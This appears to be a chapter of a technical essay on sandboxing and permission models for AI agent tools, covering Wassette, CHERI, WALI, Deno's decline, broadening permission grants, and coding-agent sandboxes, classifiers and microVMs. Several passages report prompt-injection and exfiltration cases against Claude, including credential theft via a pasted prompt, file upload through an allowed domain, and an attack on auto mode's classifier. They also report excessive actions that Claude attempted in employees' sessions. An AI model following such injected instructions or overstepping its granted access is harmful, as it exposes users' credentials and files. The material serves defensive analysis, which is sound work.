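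WASI has changed its main interfaces twice since 2019. The runtimes keep finished components working despite these changes, but an author who returns to a tool after two years may find that the examples and libraries now use newer interfaces.

### Moving a tool server to Wassette

Agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a language model's application to call outside programs. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. Many users start a server with a single command, and it then runs with all the user's access.

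Microsoft's Wassette, which the company presented in Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025), is an MCP server that runs other people's tools as WebAssembly components. Each component has its own permissions, so a tool that fetches web pages need not have the files that a sales tool reads. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* states plainly that developers would have to rewrite existing MCP servers. For the sales tool, the work would go roughly like this:

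1. The author describes the tool in WIT, as in the example above.
2. The author keeps the function that computes and posts the totals and removes the code that made it a server, because Wassette now handles the protocol.
3. The author replaces whatever WASI lacks and compiles the result into a component.
4. The user loads the component and grants it access, either with commands or in a policy file:

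```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Read sales figures and post totals"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://sales/**"
        access: ["read"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "reports.example.com"
  environment:
    allow:
      - key: "API_TOKEN"
```

The first two steps are easy for a tool this small, and the author may end up with less code than before. Compatibility costs appear in the third step. If the tool uses pandas, the author has to get its compiled extensions working in WebAssembly or compute the sum with Python's own `csv` module. A server that starts another program, such as Git, is harder to port because WASI provides no way to start another program. Its author would need a library that does Git's work and compiles to WebAssembly. Even an existing WebAssembly program needs adapting if it is not already a component.

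The policy takes little effort for a tool that contacts one known address. A tool that fetches arbitrary pages needs a new permission for each site, which raises the question of how users respond to repeated requests.

Microsoft's developers thought the security was worth the rewriting, but they called porting "the biggest barrier to adoption" and were exploring AI tools to reduce the work. This is unusually direct evidence for the compatibility explanation, although it is the developers' opinion and not a survey of people who decided against Wassette. In the same document, the developers described containers as perhaps the most common secure way to run MCP servers, since containers require no changes to the server's code. They complained that users of containers have difficulty finding out and controlling which sites a tool contacts.

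In May 2026, Wassette's README, as copied by MCP Directory's *wassette*, still carried a warning that the project was in early development and not ready for production. In mid-June, GitPedia's *Wassette* listed version 0.4.0, from 4 February, as the latest release. Four months without a release may mean that work has slowed, but Ecosyste.ms had recorded changes to the code as late as January, and Microsoft had not archived the project then.

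### Keeping the calls that programs already use

Porting can take little work when designers put compatibility first, as they did with CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International. On a CHERI processor, each pointer in a C program is a capability that includes the limits of the memory it may reach, and the hardware stops any access outside them. Most C code only needs recompiling. Programmers have to change code that, for example, stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, because doing so loses the limits.

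In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), Robert Watson and Ben Laurie, two of Capsicum's designers, and Alexander Richardson reported on a trial in which one engineer spent three months adapting a desktop system of about six million lines of C and C++. The engineer changed 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. The people who ran the trial had helped develop CHERI, and software that starts and displays windows may still have faults in untested parts. Even so, the percentage is far below the 16% that `gzip` needed for Capsicum.

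The two figures measure different things. CHERI protects memory but does not restrict `open`, so a recompiled program can still read every file its user can. CHERI is worth the porting effort as a defense against attackers who exploit programming errors, but it gives little protection against a deliberately malicious tool that opens the user's files in the normal way.

In 2023, the company Wasmer introduced WASIX, an extension of WASI that adds `fork`, threads, sockets and other Unix features. Wasmer demonstrated it with the Bash shell and the download tool curl, which both rely on calls that the first version of WASI lacked. Programs built for WASIX need a runtime that supports it, which in practice mostly means Wasmer's.

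The WebAssembly Linux Interface (WALI) passes Linux system calls almost directly to the kernel. In *Empowering WebAssembly with Thin Kernel Interfaces* (2025), Arjun Ramesh and colleagues describe running Bash, the database SQLite and the caching server Memcached on it. These programs are more demanding than most agent tools, so the approach removes much of the porting work. The evidence comes from WALI's own designers, as it does for Capsicum and CHERI.

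One objection to such interfaces is that they restore the authority that WASI removed. This applies only weakly to WASIX, because Wasmer's users still choose which directories a program sees and whether it may use the network. It applies fully to WALI, because a program that can make any Linux call can open any path available to the process that runs it. One such path, `/proc/self/mem`, gives access to that process's memory, including the runtime's, so the runtime must block it to keep the program sandboxed.

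Ramesh and colleagues answer that access control belongs in a separate layer. Developers could implement WASI as a WebAssembly module on top of WALI, and restricted programs could call only WASI. The runtime would then contain less code, and a mistake in the file-access rules would be less likely to endanger the runtime's memory.

This is a sound way to build WASI, but it doesn't let Bash run under WASI's restrictions. A program confined by the upper layer again loses access to the Linux calls, and one that uses the lower layer directly has ambient authority unless somebody adds another filter. For an untrusted tool that needs those calls, WALI's remaining advantage over a container is that one compiled file can run on different processors, which matters little to a user whose tools already run on Linux.

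## Deno's return to Node.js compatibility

WASIX and WALI restore the Unix calls that WASI's designers left out. Deno, a JavaScript runtime, went through a similar reversal. Its developers released it in 2020 with access blocked by default and no support for packages written for Node.js, then spent years adding Node's interfaces. In October 2026 the web infrastructure company Cloudflare bought Deno, and the developers announced that they would stop work on the runtime a year later. Ryan Dahl, who created both Node and Deno, cited Node compatibility as one of the reasons.

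### Permission flags

A JavaScript version of the sales script might look like this under Deno, with the function that adds up the months coming from someone else's package:

```ts
import { monthlyTotals } from "monthly-totals";

const text = await Deno.readTextFile("sales.csv");
await fetch("https://reports.example.com/totals", {
  method: "POST",
  headers: { Authorization: "Bearer " + Deno.env.get("API_TOKEN") },
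  body: JSON.stringify(monthlyTotals(text)),
});
```

The user names the permitted file, server and environment variable when starting it:

```
deno run --allow-read=sales.csv --allow-net=reports.example.com \
    --allow-env=API_TOKEN sales.ts
```

Without the flags, the script would fail at `readTextFile`, or Deno would prompt for permission if the user was at a terminal. Separate flags control writing files and starting other programs.

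The design goes back to Dahl's 2018 talk about his regrets over Node. According to *Cloudflare rachète Deno pour améliorer son modèle de programmation Workers*, an article on a French programming site, one regret was that Node had broken the sandbox of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. V8 alone has no functions for opening files or connections, but Node adds them and by default lets any script call them with the user's full access. Deno's versions of these functions pass each request to code outside V8, which checks it against the flags before making a system call. Deno's founding announcement went further and proposed custom runtimes that left out functions such as file access, much as CloudABI left out `open`.

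Deno resembles a capability system because a program starts with no access and the user decides what to add. With the flags above, the sales script can't read any other file or contact any other server. But `readTextFile` receives a string, as `cp` does, and succeeds because of a flag that doesn't appear in the calling code. The script's authority is therefore still ambient.

The flags also apply to the whole process, not to each module. The `monthly-totals` package needs only some text, yet it could read `API_TOKEN` and post false totals to the reporting service. In Hardened JavaScript, the script could load the package into a compartment and give it only the text. Deno's developers could have built something similar, with functions that accept open files and connections instead of names, but almost no existing Node package would have worked with it unchanged.

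### From Deno 1.0 to Cloudflare

Deno 1.0 came out on 13 May 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Deno (software)*. Its programs imported modules from web addresses and could not use npm, the public collection of packages for Node, so programmers had to find or write replacements. Kitson Kelly, an early contributor who became the Deno company's third employee, had already written a web framework called oak because he thought Deno needed its own libraries.

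Kelly (2026) recalls in *The Demise of Deno* that the developers argued about how far to support Node. He opposed Node support as a slippery slope that would take people away from improving the platform, while Dahl tried to convince him that Deno's existence depended on it. Dahl's view prevailed, and Deno gained support for npm packages in 2022.

Deno 2, released in October 2024, focused on Node compatibility. DevClass' *Deno version 2.0 is nearly done* (2024) lists support for more of Node's interfaces, better support for its older module system, and the addition of `process`, a global object that many Node libraries use. The developers also removed the global name `window`, which they had provided to help browser code run. Some libraries checked for `window` to detect a browser, and so misbehaved in Deno. Deno 2 also began to distinguish its own permission denials from those of the operating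 system, as Capsicum does.

The work continued into 2026. heise's *Deno 2.7 sharpens Node.js compatibility and stabilizes Temporal* describes fixes to the interfaces that Node programs use to start other programs and run parallel threads. The stated goal was to run existing Node applications with as few changes as possible.

On 18 March 2026, Kelly's social media feeds filled with news of people leaving the company. A developer's blog post from that week, which daily.dev summarises, calls the departures mass layoffs.

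The sale followed on 9 October. In its announcement, Deno promised another year of monthly releases with bug fixes and security updates, after which the team will stop developing the runtime. The code will remain open source, and others may continue developing it. Deno Deploy, the company's hosting service, will close after six months. Cloudflare (2026) wanted the team to work instead on making it easier for customers to run Workers, its platform for small server programs, on their own machines.

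### The gravity well

Dahl explained the decision in a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Deno is joining Cloudflare*. He wrote that Deno had been "sucked into the gravity well of node compatibility", which forced it to behave exactly as Node does. He saw little point in reimplementing something that already worked: "Marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough." In an interview with the technology site The Register, excerpted in Slashdot's *Deno Acquired by Cloudflare, Will Work on Open Source Self-Hosting Platform* (2026), he said that "you can't really deviate from Node.js very much" and that, to win users, the team had to backpedal on some of its original promises.

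He does not explain how compatibility reduced the value of the permissions, but the process is fairly easy to reconstruct. Suppose a user wants an npm package that turns the sales totals into a PDF. The package reads fonts from several system directories, looks for settings in environment variables, and starts a separate program to draw the pages. At first it fails in Deno because Deno lacks the Node functions it calls.

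Deno's developers then add those functions. The permission checks still apply to them, so the user has to allow the font directories, the variables and the drawing program. The last of these is the most serious, because a program that Deno starts is an ordinary process with the user's normal access, and Deno's flags no longer restrict it. The user has done more work than a Node user would and has received much less protection than the flags seem to offer. (Deno also has a flag that allows everything.)

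The package's maintainers have no reason to change any of this, since their code now runs in both Node and Deno. Someone starting a new library also has less reason to write it for Deno's own interfaces, as Kelly did with oak, because an npm package reaches users of both runtimes. Over time, more of the code people run in Deno is written for the access that Node gives, and Deno's stricter runtime offers them fewer advantages over Node.

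Deno's release history supports the first half of this account well. The second half, in which users see too little benefit and stay with Node, is harder to confirm. Dahl mentions security only alongside speed and ease of use, and he doesn't say which promises the team gave up. He was also explaining why he was leaving Deno for celld, his newer system for running server programs across many machines, and he was eager to promote it.

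In May 2025 he had described compatibility very differently. In *Reports of Deno's Demise Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post on Deno's blog, he wrote that compatibility had removed a major barrier to adoption and that monthly users had more than doubled since Deno 2. The figure is the company's own and does not show how many of those users set narrow permissions. Still, the growth makes it unlikely that compatibility drove people away.

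Readers disagreed about the same point at the time. In the Hacker News thread *Reports of Deno's Demise Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, one commenter saw no good argument for taking a risk on Deno once the original benefit had gone. Another replied that compatibility was a layer on top of Deno and that much of the boldness remained, including simpler configuration. Both can be right, because users who ran npm packages lost some of the benefit of tight permissions but could still use TypeScript without extra tools.

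Refusing compatibility would probably not have saved Deno either. DevClass cites Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, in which 40.8% of developers used Node and 1.9% used Deno. Deno already supported npm packages by then, so the survey does not measure how a purer Deno, without that support, would have done. But Kelly, who had argued for the purer version, now calls Dahl's warning prescient and thinks even the best ideas would not have kept the runtime alive. On this view, compatibility kept Deno going for a few more years but made it less distinctive. Emulation had a similar effect on KeyKOS, where KeyNIX ran old programs with their old authority.

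### Bun and compatibility from the start

Bun, another JavaScript runtime, is hard to reconcile with Dahl's explanation. Its developers aimed for Node compatibility from the beginning, and DevClass reported in 2024 that Bun had won more attention than Deno as a result. If imitating Node leaves a runtime with no purpose, Bun should have suffered at least as much as Deno.

Bun's main attraction was speed, and a faster runtime also speeds up unmodified Node packages. Deno's tight permissions are worth much less to someone running an unmodified package that was written to assume unrestricted read access. Compatibility may therefore greatly reduce the advantage of a restrictive runtime while barely affecting that of a fast one.

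Bun's developers also never had to persuade anyone to abandon npm. Deno's developers first asked for new libraries and then added support for the old ones, and DevClass suggests that Dahl's team had underestimated the importance of compatibility. It also says that the compatibility work took effort away from more innovative features, as Kelly had feared.

Anthropic later acquired Bun, however, and Kelly thinks Bun has simply become the runtime for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He took the acquisition as a sign that there was little value left in being an alternative to Node. Bun shows that early compatibility can attract developers, but it is weaker evidence on whether compatibility can support a company.

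### Money, hosting and packages

The company behind Deno had to earn money, but the runtime was free. According to daily.dev's summary, the company received investments of $4.9 million and then $21 million. Investors would have expected a return from products such as Deno Deploy, and a user who set careful permissions on a laptop contributed nothing to that return.

Deploy started in 25 regions in 2021 and grew to 35, but by May 2025 it ran in six. In Deno's post, Dahl gave cost as one reason for the reduction. He also said that most customers were building applications around a database in one place, so they had little use for servers everywhere. Deno KV, the company's data store, was to stay in beta while the team worked on something else. Dahl conceded that some of the criticism was valid and that, if the company was at fault, it was for stretching itself too far.

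Kelly guessed from the departures in March 2026 that the company was running out of money, though he had left some years earlier and says he did not know the details. If he is right, the runtime might have lost its developers even with far more users, because users of a free runtime may not pay for hosting. Slashdot reports 400,000 monthly users in August 2026, which would be respectable for a volunteer project but may have been too few to support a company with investors.

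Changes in packaging also made Deno harder to follow. The blog post that daily.dev summarises describes a confused strategy, with the developers moving from web addresses to Node's `package.json` file and to JSR, a new package collection of their own. A library author who followed the company's advice in 2020 would have had to reconsider it more than once. This is only partly a separate explanation, because supporting `package.json` was a step towards Node, although compatibility did not require JSR.

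Dahl's own interests may have mattered too. He wrote that the choice to end Deno was a joint one and that he no longer thought Deno was where he could do his most important work. This fits Kelly's description of him as someone who likes to build a better version of a thing and then move on. Cloudflare already had a runtime for Workers, so it had little reason to pay for a second one.

The move does not mean giving up on capabilities. Whoever deploys a program on Workers supplies its databases and other services as objects called bindings. Bindings are closer to capabilities than Deno's flags are. Developers have to write or adapt their programs to use bindings, as they do with Wassette.

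### Node's own permissions

As Deno became more like Node, Node's developers adopted some of Deno's features. They added a permission model in version 20.0.0, in April 2023, and declared it stable in version 22.13.0, in January 2025. They also added some support for TypeScript, another of Deno's attractions. Kelly thinks competition from Deno and Bun prompted Node's revival, and that this revival left Deno and Bun without a real purpose. He has since moved most of his small projects back to Node.

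Deno supported npm packages before Node had any permission model, so Node's permissions cannot explain why Deno turned to compatibility. They could have weakened Deno later by giving cautious users a reason to stay with Node. A developer who only wanted to stop a script from writing outside one directory could now do that in Node.

Node's version was still weaker when Deno's sale was announced. It has no effect unless the user turns it on, so an ordinary Node program keeps full access. Willison, who calls permissions his favourite feature of Deno, points out that Node could allow or forbid network access only as a whole. This is a considerable loss when running untrusted code, because a user who let the sales script reach the reporting service would also let `monthly-totals` send the figures to any other server.

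Deno matters for agent runtimes because developers can run Pyodide inside it and use its permission flags to limit what the Python code reaches through its JavaScript host. Linuxiac's *Cloudflare Acquires Deno JavaScript Runtime, Core Development to End in 2027* reports that the team's work will end in October 2027. Unless other maintainers take over, the sandbox will then stop receiving security fixes. Developers who rely on it could move Pyodide to Node and control its connections with a separate proxy or firewall, or put the whole runtime in a container.

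## How narrow permissions become broad grants

Deno and Wassette let a user grant a program very little, but the user has to keep the grant narrow when something breaks. Take the JavaScript sales script, which may contact only the reporting service. Suppose that a new version of the `monthly-totals` package fetches exchange rates from another server, so the script fails. What follows often goes like this:

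1. The tool fails under a narrow policy because it, or a library inside it, needs something the policy does not list.
2. The error does not identify the smallest permission that would fix the problem.
3. The user widens the grant until the tool works.
4. Nobody narrows it again.

Deno's errors are more helpful than most. Deno's documentation gives this example:

```
error: Requires net access to "example.com", run again with the --allow-net flag
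```

The message names the server, but a user who adds `--allow-net` as suggested allows connections to every server. The documentation then shows the narrower form, which a user in a hurry may never see.

Sandboxes built into the operating system often give less information. When the kernel refuses a connection, the program may report a failed name lookup. The user can't easily tell whether the sandbox, the company's firewall or the remote server caused the failure.

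People rarely narrow a grant later, because one that is too narrow stops their work at once, while one that is too broad causes no visible trouble until somebody exploits it. To narrow it without breaking anything, they would have to retest every feature of the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to Model Context Protocol systems, describes servers that gain permissions with new features and keep them after developers drop those features. The catalogue gives no measurements to support this claim.

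### The network grant in mcp-run-python

Pydantic's mcp-run-python, which the company has since retired, let agents run Python in Pyodide and used Deno to confine Pyodide. Pyodide needed the network to download packages, so Pydantic gave the Deno process network access.

That access covered services running on the host machine as well as package servers, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026), an advisory of 9 February. Developers often run databases and administration pages that accept any request from the same computer, assuming that only its owner can send one. Code from a model could therefore reach services that the sandbox was supposed to block.

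Users could not fix this with a setting. The workarounds recommended in OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, are to edit the tool's source code to narrow or remove the network flag, or to run the tool in a container without network access.

Limiting network access to the few servers that host Pyodide's packages would probably have been enough for the downloads. But the untrusted code could still have reached those servers, because it ran in the same Deno process as the installer. In a capability design, the installer could hold the connection and pass the code only the finished package. It is unclear whether Pydantic's developers tried a narrower flag first, so the case is better evidence of what a broad grant does than of how people come to make one.

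### Broad permissions in published code

In *Welcome to Jurassic Park*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2025) examined all 5,400 packages on deno.land, Deno's own package collection, and found that developers tended to recommend coarse permissions, such as all network access, over fine ones. They attribute this to the command line, where someone who ran a program repeatedly had to approve its requests each time, type out tens or even hundreds of arguments, or grant more access than the program needed.

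The user also has to discover what the program needs. In one example, the script visibly opens a file, but the network request happens inside the `sync` function of the database package earthstar. Broad grants also weakened the separation between Deno's flags, because a program that could read any file could obtain environment variables too.

Deno 2.5 later let users save named sets of permissions in a configuration file, as OpenReplay describes. This saves retyping, but someone still has to work out which permissions to include. Deno has apparently not published figures on how many people run it with `--allow-all`, and recommendations in packages are only indirect evidence of what users type.

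MCP servers are harder to study in this way because most of them never ask for permission, so researchers have examined what their code does instead:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications. They found calls to network functions in 1,438 (56%), to system functions such as starting programs in 1,237 (48%), and to file functions in 613 (24%).
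- Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, had a language model list the access that 296 popular servers needed. It listed outgoing network access for 83.1%, environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing them for 49.3%.

The two studies probably differ so much on file access because they used different samples and methods. Neither shows how much of the access was excessive. A server that fetches web pages, for example, needs the network. A user who wants to grant less access may have no easy way to do it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offered over 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and that most applications made it hard to expose only the safe ones.

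*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) directly measures excess permissions in 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions in total, of which an analysis tool classified 1,896 as necessary. Wildcards inflate the total granted, because a single entry can stand for thousands of permissions. A more informative figure is that 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than the tool classified as necessary. These developers were configuring cloud services, not agents, but they also had to guess what a program would need and saw an error if they guessed too low.

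None of these studies tracked the same grants over time, so they show that broad permissions are common but not that those permissions started out narrow.

### What users of coding agents approve

By default, Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company published more detailed figures in August 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

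| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users with a rule they had written to allow shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The rejected plans suggest that the same people object when a question seems worth reading.

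The rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they cover only those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have a very broad one. Either way, Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that grants widen with use.

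The figure is much lower in public repositories. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups on GitHub in September 2026 and found broad permissions to run commands in the settings of 67, or 2.5%. Among the 533 setups that contained settings or scripts triggered by the agent, the share was 12.6%. People may keep their broadest rules in unpublished personal files, so the two sets of figures can both be right.

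Kapner and colleagues also had to correct their scanner, which had counted permission to run any `find` command as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code does not automatically approve that use of `find`. The researchers' separate checking program had made the same mistake. If researchers who specialise in these settings can misjudge a rule, ordinary users probably will too.

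Anthropic also paid for a controlled test of attention, a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have lowered the overall refusal rate but less easily explains the decline within sessions.

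An independent study suggests the problem is milder. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

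In the same survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, but allowing an agent to run every Python command in effect gives it that access.

No comparable usage figures seem to be public for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which also has a mode with full access.

### Commands that fail inside the sandbox

Coding agents can replace many of these prompts with a sandbox. Claude Code uses sandboxing features of macOS and Linux to let commands read files and write inside the project, and it blocks network access by default. Commands that stay within these limits mostly run without a prompt.

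Some ordinary tools are incompatible with the sandbox. Docker, for example, mostly works by sending requests to a background service outside it. Claude Code therefore lets users name commands that always run unsandboxed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a privileged process that decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and warns that a persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click can make that process grant an exception.

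An exception of this kind usually grants much more access than the command needs. A command that needs one blocked connection runs entirely outside the sandbox, with all of the user's ordinary access, as does a program that Deno starts.

Anthropic made a similar exception for local MCP servers in Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork first ran the servers inside a virtual machine, but updates to the virtual machine broke their dependencies, and administrators had trouble auditing them. Some servers could not work there because they needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic moved the servers out of the virtual machine and now treats them like any other software a user installs. Code that the agent runs stays inside the virtual machine.

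The code editor Zed prevents its sandboxed agent from making network requests and from writing to `.git`, the directory where Git keeps a project's history. Writing to `.git` is risky because Git can later run scripts from that directory outside the sandbox. But a normal `git commit` also writes there, so the agent needs an exception to commit.

Cursor, another code editor, reports that its sandboxed agents ask for permission most often to reach the internet. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum also reported failed name lookups, problems with the search tool ripgrep, and a shell that would not start on a new version of macOS because it read system settings the sandbox had not allowed. These are individual complaints, so they don't establish how often such failures happen. In cases like the shell failure, a user may not know what to permit, since somebody who opens a terminal does not expect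 to need permission for system settings.

### Installing packages

An agent that writes code often needs a package its user has not installed. Many tasks become impossible if the operator forbids all installation, but permission to install packages also lets the installer connect to the network and download code that strangers wrote. Some packages run scripts during installation, before anyone has imported them.

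Filtering by address does little to separate safe packages from dangerous ones, because a package index serves both from the same servers. A list of approved packages is safer, but the operator has to predict every package the model will import, along with all the dependencies. In Anthropic's newer mode, a classifier replaces permission prompts and makes an exception for packages already listed in the project's files. That is sensible for an established project, but it does not help with a new script whose dependencies the model has just chosen.

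Another method is to install everything first and then restrict network access. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, runs each MCP server in a container and applies firewall rules after the container downloads the server's package. The installed server can contact only approved addresses, but a malicious installation script would run before the rules took effect.

Some users also accept code without specifying which version. Kapner and colleagues found that 9.8% of the setups they examined started an MCP package without fixing its version, so the same configuration could install different code later. Fixing the version makes the choice explicit, though the package's own dependencies may still change.

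Even a short list of permitted addresses can allow more than it seems to. Cowork's sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's service because the product uses it constantly. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload other files through that service to someone else's account. Anthropic concluded that an approved domain is better understood as a "capability grant", since it gives access to every function available at that address. Some package registries likewise accept uploads at the same address they use for downloads.

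Anthropic fixed Cowork with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. This is closer to a capability than the original list was, because the token identifies the account as well as permitting the request. For packages, an operator could provide a read-only copy of an index, which would allow only downloads. Operators may share such a copy among many sandboxes, but a 2026 report describes separately sandboxed agents passing instructions to each other through a shared package cache.

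### Generating the policy

If people write broad policies because narrow ones are tedious to write, a program could write the narrow ones. In AgentBound, one model drafts five lists of the access an MCP server needs, and a second model combines them. It cost $99.25 to produce these lists for 296 servers, along with a second set in Android's permission vocabulary for comparison.

Bühler and colleagues sent 96 generated policies to the servers' developers for review, and about three quarters received no reply. Developers accepted 17 and rejected four, and four more were still under discussion. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore the share accepted among 21 verdicts. The developers who answered may not be typical, and some may have approved a plausible list without checking it.

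The mistakes developers described gave servers too much access. One server had permission to read files although it only contacted a web service. Another developer wanted access limited to particular environment variables, but AgentBound's generated policies list only kinds of access, and the user later chooses the exact directories, variables and addresses. A policy can therefore rule out whole kinds of access, but the user still has to make the choice that most easily becomes too broad.

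Asking users to write rules in advance seems to work poorly. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked fewer excessive actions than either case-by-case approval or review by a model. Most participants' rules told the agent to ask, and participants then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted.

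### Sandboxes that need fewer prompts

A default with less access can reduce permission prompts as well as risk, if most work fits inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies counted different things for different users, so the figures do not show which sandbox is better. Each company measured its own sandbox, but a large reduction is plausible because editing files and running tests seldom require the internet.

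Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes how version 2.0 ran commands automatically without network access, which Cursor's developers initially preferred to very detailed lists of permitted commands. According to Cursor, version 2.5 then let users allow access to their own list of domains, to that list plus Cursor's defaults, or to everything. The first two options are useful compromises, but the third gives a frustrated user a quick way to get rid of any error caused by the network restrictions.

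Opening the network is riskier when the sandbox lets commands read many files, as Claude Code's does. In such a sandbox, only the network block stops a command from sending what it reads off the machine. A user who allows all connections to get an installation working removes that protection, even though the file rules have not changed.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users must configure each new kind of access. Sandboxing leaves users with fewer decisions, but the remaining ones are no easier. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment. That is reasonable if the environment is tightly restricted, but users may remain just as confident after they have loosened the restrictions.

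### Classifiers in place of prompts

Anthropic's other answer is auto mode, in which a model assesses each risky action and the user sees a question only if the agent gets stuck. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

Claude Code's auto mode is a rare case of software narrowing a grant that its user had widened. When the user turns it on, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command or any Python program, because those commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, and the suspended rules return when the user leaves auto mode.

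In the test with 1,053 people, the testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 excessive actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it interrupts users much less than permission prompts do.

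Results from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work, and because a model did the grading.

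Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. In the same tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The tests didn't measure how often people choose these modes.

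A classifier also can't do much when the dangerous request appears to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have reliably prevented this.

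## The move to containers and microVMs

The security researcher Johann Rehberger also recommends running unattended agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, restricting their network access, and keeping home directories and cloud credentials away from them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*). In August 2026, Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that, he says, works 80% of the time. In a few of his runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command.

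Containers and virtual machines also run existing Linux software, so their users get isolation without giving up libraries such as pandas. From late 2025 onwards, four projects stopped using Pyodide to run Python. None of them gave missing packages as the reason, so their notices are not good evidence for the compatibility explanation.

### Opening a file in a container, gVisor and a microVM

When the sales script calls `read_csv("sales.csv")`, the Python interpreter makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. Containers, gVisor and microVMs each handle that request at a different point.

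When a program in a container requests a file, the request goes to the host's kernel, which looks for the file among those the container can see. Ordinary Linux programs work because this is an ordinary Linux kernel. But the kernel handles several hundred system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let a program escape to the host.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another program between the script and the host's kernel. This program intercepts the system call and answers it, and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. The UNIX Keeper in KeyNIX worked in much the same way. gVisor also has the same kind of compatibility problem, since a program fails if it needs a Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not imitated, and interception slows down programs that make many system calls.

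A microVM runs its own Linux kernel, so no other software has to imitate one. That kernel reads `sales.csv` from a virtual disk, and the host receives only requests to read parts of the disk. To escape, an attacker would normally have to compromise this kernel and then exploit a flaw in one of the microVM's few virtual devices or in the processor's support for virtualization. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is a widely used program for running microVMs.

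The extra kernel also helps compatibility. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, offers both gVisor and virtual machines, and advertises full Docker support in the virtual machines. An agent that has to build and start containers would therefore do better in a virtual machine.

### The sales script in a microVM

Suppose that an operator starts a microVM from a standard Linux image with Python, copies in `sales.csv`, sets `API_TOKEN` and allows network access. Two commands are then enough:

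```
pip install pandas requests
python report.py
```

Pip finds the wheels that the pandas and NumPy developers already publish for Linux, so nobody has to rebuild them. The script opens its file by name, adds up the months and posts the totals. The model's next version of the script could also draw a chart, start Git or use several threads.

The operator can install the packages once, save the result as an image and start later microVMs from that image. The script then needs no connection to PyPI.

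### Four projects that dropped Pyodide

Pydantic archived mcp-run-python at the end of January 2026. Pydantic's *MCP Run Python* explains that there was "no safe way to run Python within pyodide safely with reasonable latency". Python code in Pyodide can do whatever the surrounding JavaScript runtime can. It could read files available to that runtime, change how later scripts behave, or use up all the machine's memory, which Deno has no good way to limit. Pydantic does not blame Pyodide or Deno, because their developers never meant them as sandboxes for untrusted code.

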